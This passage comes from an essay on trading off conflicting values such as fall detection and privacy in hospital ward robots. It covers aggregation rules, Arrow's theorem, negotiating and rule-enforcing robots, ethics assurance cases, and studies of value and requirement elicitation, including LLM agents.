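B scores highest. With weights of 0.3 for falls and 0.7 for privacy, C scores highest, with 0.94 to B's 0.915, although it misses a fifth of all falls. C scores highest when the weight for falls is below 0.4, A when it is above about 0.94, and B in between. The hospital's staff therefore don't have to agree on an exact weight, since everyone whose weight is in the middle range can accept B.

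Weights are easier to judge when expressed as missed falls and hours of privacy. Suppose the ward has 100 falls a year and its nights last ten hours. Compared with B, C misses 15 more falls each year and adds 365 hours in which no identifiable image leaves the device. Anyone who prefers C under this rule accepts one more undetected fall for roughly every 24 hours of extra privacy. A patient might defend that exchange, but a manager who enters a weight of 0.7 in a spreadsheet may not realise she has made it.

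A weight also means little without the scale it applies to. Analysts often rescale each measure so that the worst design scores 0 and the best scores 1. B then scores 0.83 on both measures, and with the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it beats C by 0.83 to 0.70. Adding a fourth design that detects 30 per cent of falls and is no better than A on privacy reverses this result. Nobody would buy the fourth design, but it widens the range of the scale for falls. This shrinks the gap between B and C on that measure, so C now beats B by 0.92 to 0.87.

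### Floors, priorities and bargains

A hospital that does not want privacy to make up for any number of missed falls can set a minimum for fall detection. A minimum of 0.90 rules out C, however private it is. The hospital must then decide whether to maximise privacy, which leads to B, or fall detection, which leads to A.

Minimum scores of 0.97 for fall detection and 0.80 for privacy rule out every design, because A fails on privacy and both B and C fail on fall detection. The hospital then has to renegotiate a minimum, find a new design or buy nothing. It should probably check its measurements first, since B misses the fall detection minimum by only two percentage points. If B's score came from 100 staged falls, a robot that detects 97 per cent of falls in the long run would score that low or lower almost one time in five.

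If the hospital sets a floor for each quality, it does not have to decide how much privacy a detected fall is worth, but it must justify each floor. It must also accept odd results, such as rejecting a design that detects 96.9 per cent of falls with perfect privacy, just as it rejects C.

Strict priority means comparing designs on the most important value and using the next value only to break ties. If fall detection comes first, A wins, and the hospital gives up 50 points of privacy for three points of detection. If privacy comes first, C wins. B is second on both, so it can't win. The rule makes sense only if the smallest gain in the first value outweighs any loss in the second. That may be true of a smoke alarm and a patient's wish to sleep, but it is hard to believe of fall detection and privacy.

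The hospital could also choose the design whose lowest score is highest, much as Horkoff and Yu give a goal the label of its weakest part. That is again B, whose lowest score is 0.90, compared with 0.80 for C and 0.40 for A. This suits a hospital that wants no value to do badly. But someone has to judge whether detecting 80 per cent of falls is worse than keeping 90 per cent of night hours private, and the hospital would have to choose B over a design that detected every fall but scored 0.89 for privacy.

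Finally, the people concerned can negotiate. Suppose the nurses would give falls a weight of 0.8 and the patients' representatives a weight of 0.3. The nurses prefer B, then A, then C, and the representatives prefer C, then B, then A. If the hospital will buy A unless they agree, both sides gain by settling on B. If it will buy C, the representatives have no reason to accept another option. The result depends heavily on this default, so whoever chooses it has much of the power. Negotiators can at least change the options, for example by accepting B on condition that patients can cover the lens.

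| Rule | Design chosen | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | B | A gain in one value can make up for a loss in the other at a fixed rate |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 for falls and 0.7 for privacy | C | The same, at a different rate |
| Floor of 0.90 on falls, then most privacy | B | Somebody can justify the floor |
| Floors of 0.97 on falls and 0.80 on privacy | None | The same, for both floors |
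| Strict priority | A or C | Any gain in the first value outweighs any loss in the second |
| Highest lowest score | B | People can compare levels of different values |
| Negotiation | Depends on the fallback | The negotiators speak for everyone affected |

### Why no rule is neutral

A theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow helps explain why every rule has a drawback. Suppose a procedure combines voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. Arrow proved that no procedure using only the voters' rankings can meet four modest conditions together. The procedure should produce a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are. It should put one option above another if every voter does. Its ranking of two options should not depend on a third, and no single voter should dictate the result.

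Ibo van de Poel, whose values hierarchy connects values to design requirements, has surveyed ways of handling conflicting values in design. He applies Arrow's theorem to these conflicts by treating each value as a voter. The rules for choosing a robot avoid the theorem's result in different ways. A weighted sum uses more information than rankings, because it assumes that values share a unit. Choosing the design whose lowest score is highest assumes that levels of different values can be compared. Strict priority violates the theorem's condition that no single value be a dictator. Minimum thresholds separate acceptable designs from unacceptable ones without fully ranking them.

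Rankings leave out how far apart the robot designs' scores are. Design B comes second on both measures, but it would also come second if it detected 81 per cent of falls and scored 0.42 on privacy, which would make it barely better than the worst design on each measure. A procedure based on rankings alone would have to treat B the same way in both cases.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers deny that safety and privacy have a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two uses of "incommensurable". In the weaker sense, one can rank two things but not say how much better one is, as when somebody prefers oatmeal to cereal but can't measure the difference. In the stronger sense, one can't even rank them. An earlier version of the entry includes David Wiggins's idea that two values are incommensurable if there is no general way in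 which they trade off.

Even the weaker sense undermines a weighted sum. The robot's two scores both run from 0 to 1 only because the hospital wrote them that way, so the shared range doesn't make them comparable.

A hospital that buys B instead of C accepts some pictures leaving the device in return for detecting 15 more falls. A defender of weights can reply that every purchase therefore implies an exchange rate between qualities. This purchase does imply a rate for this one choice, but it does not show that the hospital has a rate for every other amount, or that it may apply one to a patient who refuses the exchange.

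Some exchanges also seem to damage the thing exchanged. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to trade friendship for money is part of what friendship is, so somebody who names a price for betraying a friend has misunderstood the relationship. Similarly, a high price would not excuse a nurse who sold a patient's photographs. Van de Poel suggests that such cases involve moral obligations, which set a minimum for a value, and that exchanges are mostly acceptable as long as they don't take the value below that minimum.

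He therefore recommends combining the rules. Designers first discard every option that breaches a clear moral obligation, then look for new options, and only then trade off values among the options that remain. If none remain, they should ask whether to build the product at all.

New options can make a conflict much milder. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the southwest. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because a closed estuary would lose its tides and salt water. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open unless a flood threatened. The ward robot's designers might similarly try a sensor that records distances instead of pictures.

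Designers can also restate a value. When manufacturers had to replace the coolant in household refrigerators, they at first took safety to mean that the coolant must not burn, which ruled out substances that were better for the climate. Some later took it to mean a low risk that the whole refrigerator would explode, and found they could achieve this with flammable coolants such as propane. The new wording may protect people less, as it did when the body-sensor team let measurements continue after a patient had withdrawn consent.

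Even then, neither option may be better, even though the two are not equal. Philosophers call such options "on a par". One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If the hospital can't decide between B and C, and still can't after C's detection rate rises from 80 to 81 per cent, the two were not equal. Goodman (2021) argues that parity sets a hard limit on AI in decision-making, because AI cannot and should not resolve some choices.

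### Who draws the line between hard and soft ethics

Van de Poel's order resembles how the engineers treat hard ethics as constraints and leave soft ethics open to trade-offs. But he starts from moral obligations, while they mostly start from the law.

The difference comes from a change in the meaning of "hard ethics". *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018) defines it as "what makes or shapes the law", with examples including the moral case against apartheid and the support for Iceland's law on proving equal pay. Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond existing regulation. In later engineering papers, hard ethics usually means the regulation itself. A patients' group that calls the law on hospital cameras too weak is therefore practising hard ethics under Floridi's definition, but merely expressing a preference under the engineers' definition.

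Floridi considers soft ethics appropriate only where regulation is already morally sound, and thought it a mistake to rely on it where governments disregard human rights or the law needs to change. In 2018 he considered the European Union the right place for it and counted the United States among the places that needed hard ethics. A manufacturer that copied its constraints from the law of a country with weak privacy rules would have very few constraints and could trade away almost everything else.

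Legislators therefore decide only in some cases whether a requirement is hard or soft. No privacy law is likely to specify what share of falls a robot must detect, and a ban on filming patients while nurses wash them may exist only because a hospital adopted one. The hospital has to decide the remaining cases, and a manufacturer has an interest in classifying as many requirements as possible as soft. Patients should be involved before the trade-offs begin, because a value classified as soft can already be traded off against others.

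### Leaving the choice until the system runs

All these rules help a hospital choose one design for everybody, but its patients may want different things. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that engineers should treat ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system collects and revises while it operates. People's preferences differ, change with the situation and may conflict, so designers can't settle them all in advance. Several behaviours may also be defensible within the limits of hard ethics.

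Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but how much the drone may disturb wildlife can depend on the season, and how closely it may film on whether people live nearby. At design time, engineers would write "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how the system acquires, updates and enforces preferences. One for the ward robot might be: "The robot shall ask each patient on admission how often it may check on her, and shall let her change her answer at any time." A tester can check that requirement without knowing what any patient will say.

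Autili and colleagues set out a research agenda rather than a solution. They want systems to negotiate over several values without reducing them to a single number, and they point out that choosing who takes part is itself an ethical matter. They leave open how to include affected people who can't take part, such as the residents under the drone or a patient with dementia.

### Robots that negotiate

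*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from an overlapping team, in which two robots serving different people negotiate which of them may use something first. Each person fills in an ethical profile by grading statements such as "give precedence to injured people", usually from 1 to 5. The grades can differ between an airport and a hospital. Each person also tells the robot which conditions apply to them, such as being injured or late for a flight.

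In their example, the robots are pushing Alice and Bob in wheelchairs through an airport and reach a lift that holds only one of them. Alice is injured. Bob is elderly and about to miss his flight. Alice's profile gives 3 to injured people, 2 to elderly people and 5 to people in an emergency. The negotiation goes as follows:

1. Bob's robot reveals that he is elderly. By Alice's grades that is worth 2, less than the 3 for her own injury, so her robot refuses.
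2. Alice's robot reveals her injury. Bob's robot refuses in turn, because he is in a hurry.
3. Bob's robot adds the emergency. By Alice's grades his claim is now worth 2 + 5 = 7, so her robot gives way.

The robots reveal one condition at a time and never exchange profiles, which limits what strangers learn. A person may also keep a condition private, but her robot then can't use it to argue for her. For example, a passenger who doesn't disclose her pregnancy may have to wait longer for the lift.

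Memon and colleagues ran the system on two small TurtleBot 4 robots, using ten invented people, 17 graded statements and 27 possible conditions. Each of the 45 possible pairs of people negotiated four times in each setting.

| Result | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

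A negotiation took 0.672 seconds on average and never much more than a second. In a stress test with 100 graded statements and 100 active conditions per person, the average rose to 11.5 seconds, but a real passenger is unlikely to have 100 relevant conditions. For 16 of the 45 pairs, the outcome differed between the airport and the hospital, so the grades for each setting affected the decision.

Every outcome matched the one a researcher had worked out by hand from the profiles and a second researcher had checked. This is good evidence that the software applies its rule correctly, but not that Alice would accept the result, because she is fictional. The 180 runs also amount to only 45 distinct cases, because a pair always got the same result in the same setting.

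Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, adapt the method to a situation closer to the ward's, where a robot is helping one person when another interrupts. The robot argues both sides internally, judging each person's claim by the other's profile. In simulation, again with fictional users, all 90 cases matched the expected outcome. Decisions took 1 to 1.6 seconds, including about one second to load the second person's data.

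The negotiation still uses a weighted sum, because each robot adds up grades. In the hospital test, Alice's profile gives 4 to people who urgently need a diagnostic test, 3 to elderly people and 2 to people who don't speak the local language. An elderly person who doesn't speak the language and has a routine appointment therefore scores 5 and goes ahead of the urgent case, unless the robot's built-in emergency behaviour overrides the scores. Alice may not have meant her grades to be added up this way.

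Generous passengers also have to give way more often. An injured passenger who gives 5 to the injured and 1 to everyone else would give way only to somebody with at least six other relevant conditions, while a considerate passenger would keep letting her go first. Reichert and colleagues guard against some false claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm a late flight, and leave fully strategic behaviour to future work. Scanning a pass would not detect selfish grades, because the passengers who give them are not lying.

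When the robots can't agree, they use a fallback such as first come, first served. Both papers describe this fallback as drawing on hard ethics, although no law has to require it. In RobEthiChor's tests, about a quarter of the runs ended without agreement and would have needed the fallback. The designers had therefore made an ethical choice in advance for cases that people's preferences could not settle.

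### Planning for the conflict instead

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, do more of this work during development. Developers start from cautious guesses about what people value, build a simple model of a traffic situation and search it for conflicts. In one example, an automated car overtakes a cyclist at a legal distance but still frightens her. The developers show cyclists such scenes in different conditions, and may learn that splashing water or noise bothers them too. They then correct the model and search again.

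The result is a description of when the car may follow a given ranking of values and when it must hand over control. Rakow and colleagues also want systems to look for missed conflicts after release, so they do not reject runtime methods entirely. Their approach fits Goodman's view better than automated negotiation does, because a person can make the hardest choices. It depends on developers anticipating where those choices will arise and on somebody being available to make them.

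The hospital could combine the two approaches for the patient who sits on the floor at four in the morning and doesn't want anyone fetched. When she is admitted, the robot could ask what it should do if this happens, and she might tell it to wait ten minutes. The hospital could rule out waiting if she has hit her head. But if the robot can't tell whether a sleeping pill has confused her, handing the decision to a person means fetching the nurse, which she asked it not to do.

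## Checking the running system and arguing that the goal is met

The hospital can't approve "respects the patient's choices" just once, as it might approve the ward robot's weight. A patient who told the robot on admission to wait ten minutes before fetching anyone may change their mind after a night on a cold floor. Patients also leave and new ones arrive. The ward may start taking people recovering from strokes, whose slurred speech is new to the robot, or the manufacturer may replace the speech software. People's idea of respectful behaviour can also change as they get used to having a machine at the bedside.

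A rule can also start to produce wrong behavior without being changed. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firefighting drone that sounds an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, which the rule treats as a sign of fire. On a 36 °C summer afternoon with no fire, the rule no longer requires the drone to leave the person in peace, although the same software behaved well in spring.

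De Sanctis and colleagues propose an assurance process that continues after release. People elicit the rules, check them formally, build software to enforce them and then run it. Signals from any of these phases can prompt them to revise the rules, and they can upload a new set while the system is running.

### A robot for patients with diabetes

The same team built and tested such a system, SLEEC@run.time, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. The system enforces SLEEC rules of the form "when this, then that, unless". In the test scenario, a humanoid robot works in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. A smartwatch sends the robot each patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trend. The robot counts exercise repetitions with its camera, reminds patients about meals and calls staff when something is wrong.

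The team wrote nine rules with 23 clauses. For each clause, they recorded which of six principles it upholds and which it infringes. The principles are privacy, dignity, beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, and explainability with transparency. The table gives their entries for two of the rules.

| Situation | What the robot does | Upholds | Infringes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has stopped exercising | Shows the next exercise after one minute | Beneficence | None |
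| She did too few repetitions | Encourages her | Beneficence | None |
| It has already encouraged her | Asks her on its screen how to go on | Autonomy, dignity | Beneficence |
| The exercise has caused a physical problem | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse | Dignity, non-maleficence, explainability | Beneficence |
| She asks for food outside mealtimes | Explains why she can't eat now | Beneficence, non-maleficence, explainability | Autonomy, dignity |
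| Her glucose is low when she asks | Gives her an approved snack and informs a nurse | Autonomy, dignity, non-maleficence | None |

A patient who thinks adults should be free to eat when they like can see from the fifth row that the designers knew they were overriding her, and she can dispute the rule. But the entries aren't quantified, so she can't tell how much dignity the designers traded for how much health.

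The enforcement software surrounds the robot's own program with a loop of four steps:

1. Monitor: turn sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A room at 26 °C or more, for example, counts as "too warm".
2. Analyse: find the clauses that apply.
3. Plan: work out the resulting obligations, such as alerting a nurse.
4. Execute: translate the obligations into tasks, which the robot carries out ahead of anything else it had planned.

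The team divides the robot's possible situations into three regions of an ethical state space. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule is triggered. In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule's conditions hold, and the robot can return to the respectful region by doing what the rule requires. For example, when a patient stops exercising, the robot is in the critical region until it shows her the next exercise. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot return. It enters this region if it has no rules, if its rules are incomplete, or if it fails to carry out an obligation.

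The team states that this definition of the respectful region assumes the rules are complete. Suppose a patient cries quietly while she exercises. No rule covers crying, so the software places the robot in the respectful region. If the rules should have covered crying, the robot is actually in the disregarding region, and the software cannot detect this.

### What the tests measured

Four academics reviewed the rules in individual interviews, and the team revised the rules after each interview. One reviewer suggested a rule for patients who complain of being tired. The reviewers disagreed about the clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought it protected her autonomy, but the team agreed with another reviewer, who thought it merely reflected a legal requirement. The last reviewer proposed only minor changes. This is modest evidence that the rules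 are complete, because all four reviewers had published on SLEEC rules and the team did not interview patients, nurses or dieticians.

To measure adherence, the team generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and listed the obligations that the rules required in each. A small TurtleBot 4 robot supplied the simulated conditions, and the enforcement software ran on a workstation connected to it by WiFi. The software produced the expected obligations in all 750 cases. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 104, to turn a condition into an instruction.

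The team also ran 5,500 tests on 110 artificial rule sets. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. For a set about as large as a published one for a driverless car, evaluation averaged 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

The team demonstrated only the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, and reported no measurements from that demonstration. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, such as the exercise rule's one-minute rest.

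The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as written to the conditions it receives. Because the tests bypassed the robot's sensors, they do not show whether it can tell that a patient is tired or in pain. They also cannot reveal a mistake in the rules themselves, and the mealtime rule seems to contain one. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her. There are three exceptions, in this order:

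- If she is asleep, it wakes her gently, and alerts a nurse if that fails within five minutes.
- If she is in REM sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse.
- If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts a nurse.

The team's formula nests these exceptions, so the robot alerts a nurse about hypoglycaemia only when the patient is in REM sleep. If the patient is awake and at the same risk, the robot reminds her to eat. The robot's ordinary health monitoring might still raise the alarm, but the reminder would pass a test because the expected answers follow the same formula. A diabetes nurse would probably have questioned the rule.

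The exercise rule has a similar order, but here it is deliberate. The robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged a patient who did too few repetitions. A patient who finishes every repetition with a painful knee would therefore see the next exercise. The team chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and left severe problems to the robot's main program.

### From evidence to a claim

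The 750 test cases support a claim about software, whereas a hospital wants to make a claim about how a robot treats patients. Engineers can connect the two with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Its main parts are:

- Claim: the statement that the case should support.
- Context: the setting, the people and the meaning of the terms.
- Argument: the reasons why the evidence and any narrower claims support the main claim.
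- Evidence: test results, logs, interviews and other observations.
- Counter-argument: a doubt about any of the other parts. Engineers call it a "defeater", the same word that some authors use for an exception to a SLEEC rule.

Engineers developed these cases mainly for safety. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Britain's offshore industry formally adopted them after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988.

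Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* adapts four principles from a British defence standard on safety. Developers must define the ethical requirements, preserve their intent when breaking them down into design requirements, and show that the vehicle satisfies them. They must also find and reduce any conflicts that emerge later because the roads have changed or the vehicle has kept learning.

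Much of Menon and Alexander's template concerns who bears the risk. A car can drive closer to a small car than to a lorry, which makes a collision less dangerous for its own passengers, or closer to the lorry, which makes a collision less dangerous for other people. Either design may reduce the overall risk as far as is practicable, so Menon and Alexander ask developers to state their priorities by choosing from ten "risk profiles", such as reducing the most likely harms or protecting a particular group.

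Two of the profiles concern fairness, and they could lead to different choices of software for a ward robot. Suppose the robot ignores 1 per cent of refusals from most patients and 20 per cent from patients with a strong accent. "Fairness in improvement" favours an update that lowers both rates by half a percentage point, while "fairness in outcome" favours one that leaves the lower rate unchanged and halves the higher one.

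The template accepts any motive, including a wish to avoid bad publicity, as long as developers state it and justify the vehicle's behaviour by local norms. Menon and Alexander want the people affected to see the developers' actual reasons, including unattractive ones. They concede that nobody can show a vehicle to be "100% ethical", so they limit the main claim to what is reasonably practicable. They had not yet tried the template on a working system.

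Porter and colleagues set a more demanding standard in their template, PRAISE, where the use of a system is ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection is reasonable only if the person objecting is also looking for an arrangement that others could accept.

Separate arguments about benefits, harms and human autonomy each produce a table of who is affected and how. A further argument, about justice, uses all three tables and must show that no group bears only risks and that any group gaining very little is compensated. In an imagined robo-taxi service, for example, human taxi drivers might need retraining or new jobs. Under these rules, a large benefit to passengers cannot cancel out the harm to drivers, although it could in a weighted sum.

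The argument about autonomy has five parts. The system should not unduly steer people or deceive them, and it should respond to considerations they would endorse. People should also be able to give informed consent and to physically stop the system. A ward robot that left whenever someone refused it would meet only some of these conditions.

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the template to Dora, an automated system that telephones patients, most often after cataract surgery. In one review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call (60 per cent) then needed no appointment with a clinician. In four workshops, the team concluded that patients give only limited consent, which Dora's users infer when patients answer and stay on the line. Individual clinicians generally have no say in whether Dora is used, yet they may be blamed for its mistakes. The team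 had not expected clinicians to be so exposed.

That finding suggests the template can reveal problems its users were not looking for. It is weaker support for the team's view that many of the risks to patients are under control, because the participants came from the university that developed the template and the company that developed Dora. Patients and a wider range of clinicians were to join later. Dora's patients also have an advantage over those on the ward, because they can refuse by hanging up even if the software doesn't understand them.

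### A small case for the ward robot

A case for the ward robot might begin with the claim "at night, on this ward, the robot respects refusals". The context would specify that a whisper or a wave counts as a refusal, and that the patient is in bed and has not fallen. The argument is that the claim holds if five narrower claims hold.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises refusals | It passed the trials on a mock ward | The volunteers were healthy and wide awake |
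| It leaves within 5 seconds | Its own records | The clock may start only when the software notices a refusal |
| It does not return without a new reason | Records of its visits | Somebody has to decide what counts as a new reason |
| It does not discourage refusals | Recordings of how it speaks, and refusal rates for another robot | Some patients may have given up refusing |
| Respect for refusals requires nothing more | Interviews with patients in the morning | Some patients can't remember or describe the night |

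The mock-ward trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) its probability if the claim is false. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that the evidence hardly distinguishes the two. Suppose a robot that recognises real patients' refusals would pass the trials nine times in ten. A robot that fails with drowsy patients might still pass eight times in ten, because the volunteers were awake. The result is 0.1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.06.

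Now suppose that nurses on the real ward record refusals independently, and that a good robot would pass this check with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.1. The result is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough estimates such as "high" or "low". Even so, the comparison is a good reason to spend money on observing the ward before running another few hundred trials with volunteers.

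The last row of the table is the weakest part of the case, and more trials would not strengthen it. The case depends on the first four claims being complete, just as the ethics-respectful region depends on complete rules. A robot could satisfy all four and still report every refusal to the patient's daughter, who then phones the patient to scold her. Nobody who wrote the claims had thought of that. Bloomfield and Rushby would make completeness a separate "side claim" with its own evidence. Interviews can reveal missing claims but can't establish that none remain.

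Adding claims to close the gaps lowers the hospital's confidence that all of them are true. If the five claims are independent and the hospital has 95 per cent confidence in each, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

### Confirmation bias and ethical decoration

A team writing a case for its own robot is likely to look for evidence in the robot's favour. Safety engineers know this danger from the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, which called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The review also described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

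Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Habli and Alexander also helped write the two ethical templates, so this concession comes from people who favour the method. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, a message to a system safety mailing list, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, but it does not show that a hospital's reviewers would avoid the bias as well as those engineers do.

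Flaws in an ethical case are probably more likely to go unnoticed than flaws in a safety case. A crash can discredit a bad safety case, but when a robot ignores a man with dementia, the only sign may be that he becomes quieter. The manufacturer could go on showing the flawed case to customers for years.

Independent review is one remedy. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to join the discussion of justice so that it doesn't become a forum for the most powerful interests, as it otherwise could. They also warn against using their template as a checklist. Bloomfield and Rushby value outside reviewers too, but note that they usually arrive late and only occasionally.

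The team should therefore record its doubts from the start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, the team can refute each doubt, reduce it by changing the system or the case, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. This helps only if the doubts are serious. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search for doubts can also suffer from confirmation bias.

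Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a different team to write a "countercase", which argues that the main claim is false. This team's job is easier because one strong objection is enough. For the ward robot, the team would probably start with the patient who sits on the floor at four in the morning and doesn't want anyone fetched. The original case includes the claim that the robot respects refusals, but the case's context covers only patients in bed. The hospital would have to limit the claim to those patients or decide how the robot should treat her.

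Finally, the case should state what would reopen it. In the robo-taxi example, the city council publishes measurements of air quality and reconsiders the service if they fall below an agreed level. The hospital could reopen its case whenever:

- the manufacturer changes the speech software, or the robot moves to another ward;
- a nurse witnesses a refusal that is missing from the robot's records;
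- the number of refusals falls by a third in a month for no known reason;
- two patients or relatives make the same complaint;
- a year has passed since the last review.

The first condition matters even if the new software is better, because the old trials tested a different robot. Each condition also needs a consequence, such as keeping the robot out of patients' rooms at night until somebody has resolved the new doubt. The ward would meanwhile lose its fall detection, so its managers would have a reason to overlook a missing refusal. Somebody who doesn't have to fill the gap in the night shift should decide whether to reopen the case.

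## What studies of practice show

Value workshops, goal models, fit criteria and assurance cases take a lot of time, and a hospital will want to know whether they benefit its patients. An ideal study would have some teams treat ethics as a set of quality goals and others build the same robot in the usual way, then compare how the robots treated patients. The closest studies measure things that are easier to observe, mostly the number of values or requirements a method produces and sometimes whether a tester could check them. Neither result guarantees less harm in use, because a team can ignore the requirements it writes, and a requirement can be testable without protecting anyone.

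### Finding more values

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) had 71 master's students of information systems plan a product twice. They first drew up a product roadmap, a common planning tool that lists the features a company will add as technology, competitors and customers' needs change. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on ethical theory, the students analysed the same product with Value-based Engineering's three questions about consequences, character and duty. Twelve students worked on an app for bicycle couriers and 24 on a smart teddy bear. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine start-up that fits the description of TM.

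| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that named or implied a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of stakeholders mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Classes of value covered, such as technical or social | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Part of the difference comes from the instructions. In the ethical task the students had to identify harms, while in the roadmap task they had to consider technology, competitors and users. If the roadmap task had included the question "What could go wrong?", the students might have identified quite a few harms there too. The ethical task also had three parts and came second, when the students already knew the product well.

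Bednar and Spiekermann tried to correct for the order by counting an idea only the first time a student mentioned it, which if anything lowers the count for the ethical questions. The first of the three ethical questions, about consequences, also produced 9.3 new value ideas by itself, compared with 5.4 for the roadmap. The ethical questions therefore probably help, though by less than the totals suggest.

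Ethical analyses also overlook some issues. Including repeated ideas, the roadmaps contained about 180 ideas about technical values such as IT security, while the ethical analyses contained only about 59. Environmental values made up just 1.1 per cent of the ethical ideas, and the students overlooked the electronic waste that smart toys create. Bednar and Spiekermann recommend using both methods together, which fits these figures.

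The study measured how many value ideas the students had, how varied they were and how rare. Nobody rated the ideas' usefulness or built the products. Spiekermann also helped to develop the method. More worryingly, Bednar found in a dissertation that participants stayed optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves. A student might note that constant play with a smart teddy bear may hold back a child's creativity, but somebody must still change the toy to prevent that harm.

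### Finding requirements with language models

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, asked whether language models could draft ethical requirements from a short description of a system. They gave one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, four roles. The requirements engineer wrote a draft, the quality assurance agent looked for vague or overloaded requirements, the ethics advocate criticised the draft on transparency, fairness and data, and an assistant wrote up the final version. Each critic had at most two turns. For comparison, they also gave the same model a single prompt.

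They tried both approaches on two applications, one that detects fake reviews in Arabic and one that translates Saudi Sign Language. For each application, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on it for one to three years. The interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, used 12 cards about ethical topics, and produced 8 requirements for the fake-review detector and 13 for the sign language translator. They counted a generated requirement as correct if it matched one of these.

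The paper reports that the four agents achieved a recall of 81.08 per cent, against 75.0 per cent for the single prompt. Recall normally means the share of the reference list that a method finds, but the headline figures count something else. If three generated requirements match the same human requirement, they count as three successes. Counting each human requirement once removes the difference:

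| | Single prompt | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human requirements covered, fake reviews | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Human requirements covered, sign language | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Human requirements covered, both | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Headline recall | 21 ÷ (21 + 7) = 75.0% | 30 ÷ (30 + 7) = 81.08% |
| Further relevant requirements that only this approach produced | 5 | 16 |

The last row is better evidence for the four agents. They produced 53 requirements in total and the single prompt produced 45, so volume explains little of the gap. The agents' additions included letting users opt out and having a plan for incidents. However, the research team itself judged whether these additions were relevant, and its judgments favored its own method. It also ran each approach only once per application.

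Another run could have given quite different results. In one run, the single prompt produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, which is sensible for sign language in Saudi Arabia, but this detail did not appear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt. Both the single prompt and the four agents failed to require a signed consent form from everyone who contributed data for the sign-language app. The four agents also left out the requirement to tell users that their videos would go to the cloud. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model by late-2026 standards, so a current one might well miss fewer requirements.

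Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that the reference list also has gaps. One developer of a sign-language app may not know what deaf users fear about it. A model that matched all 21 requirements would have reproduced two researchers' views, and the requirements neither of them thought of could matter more.

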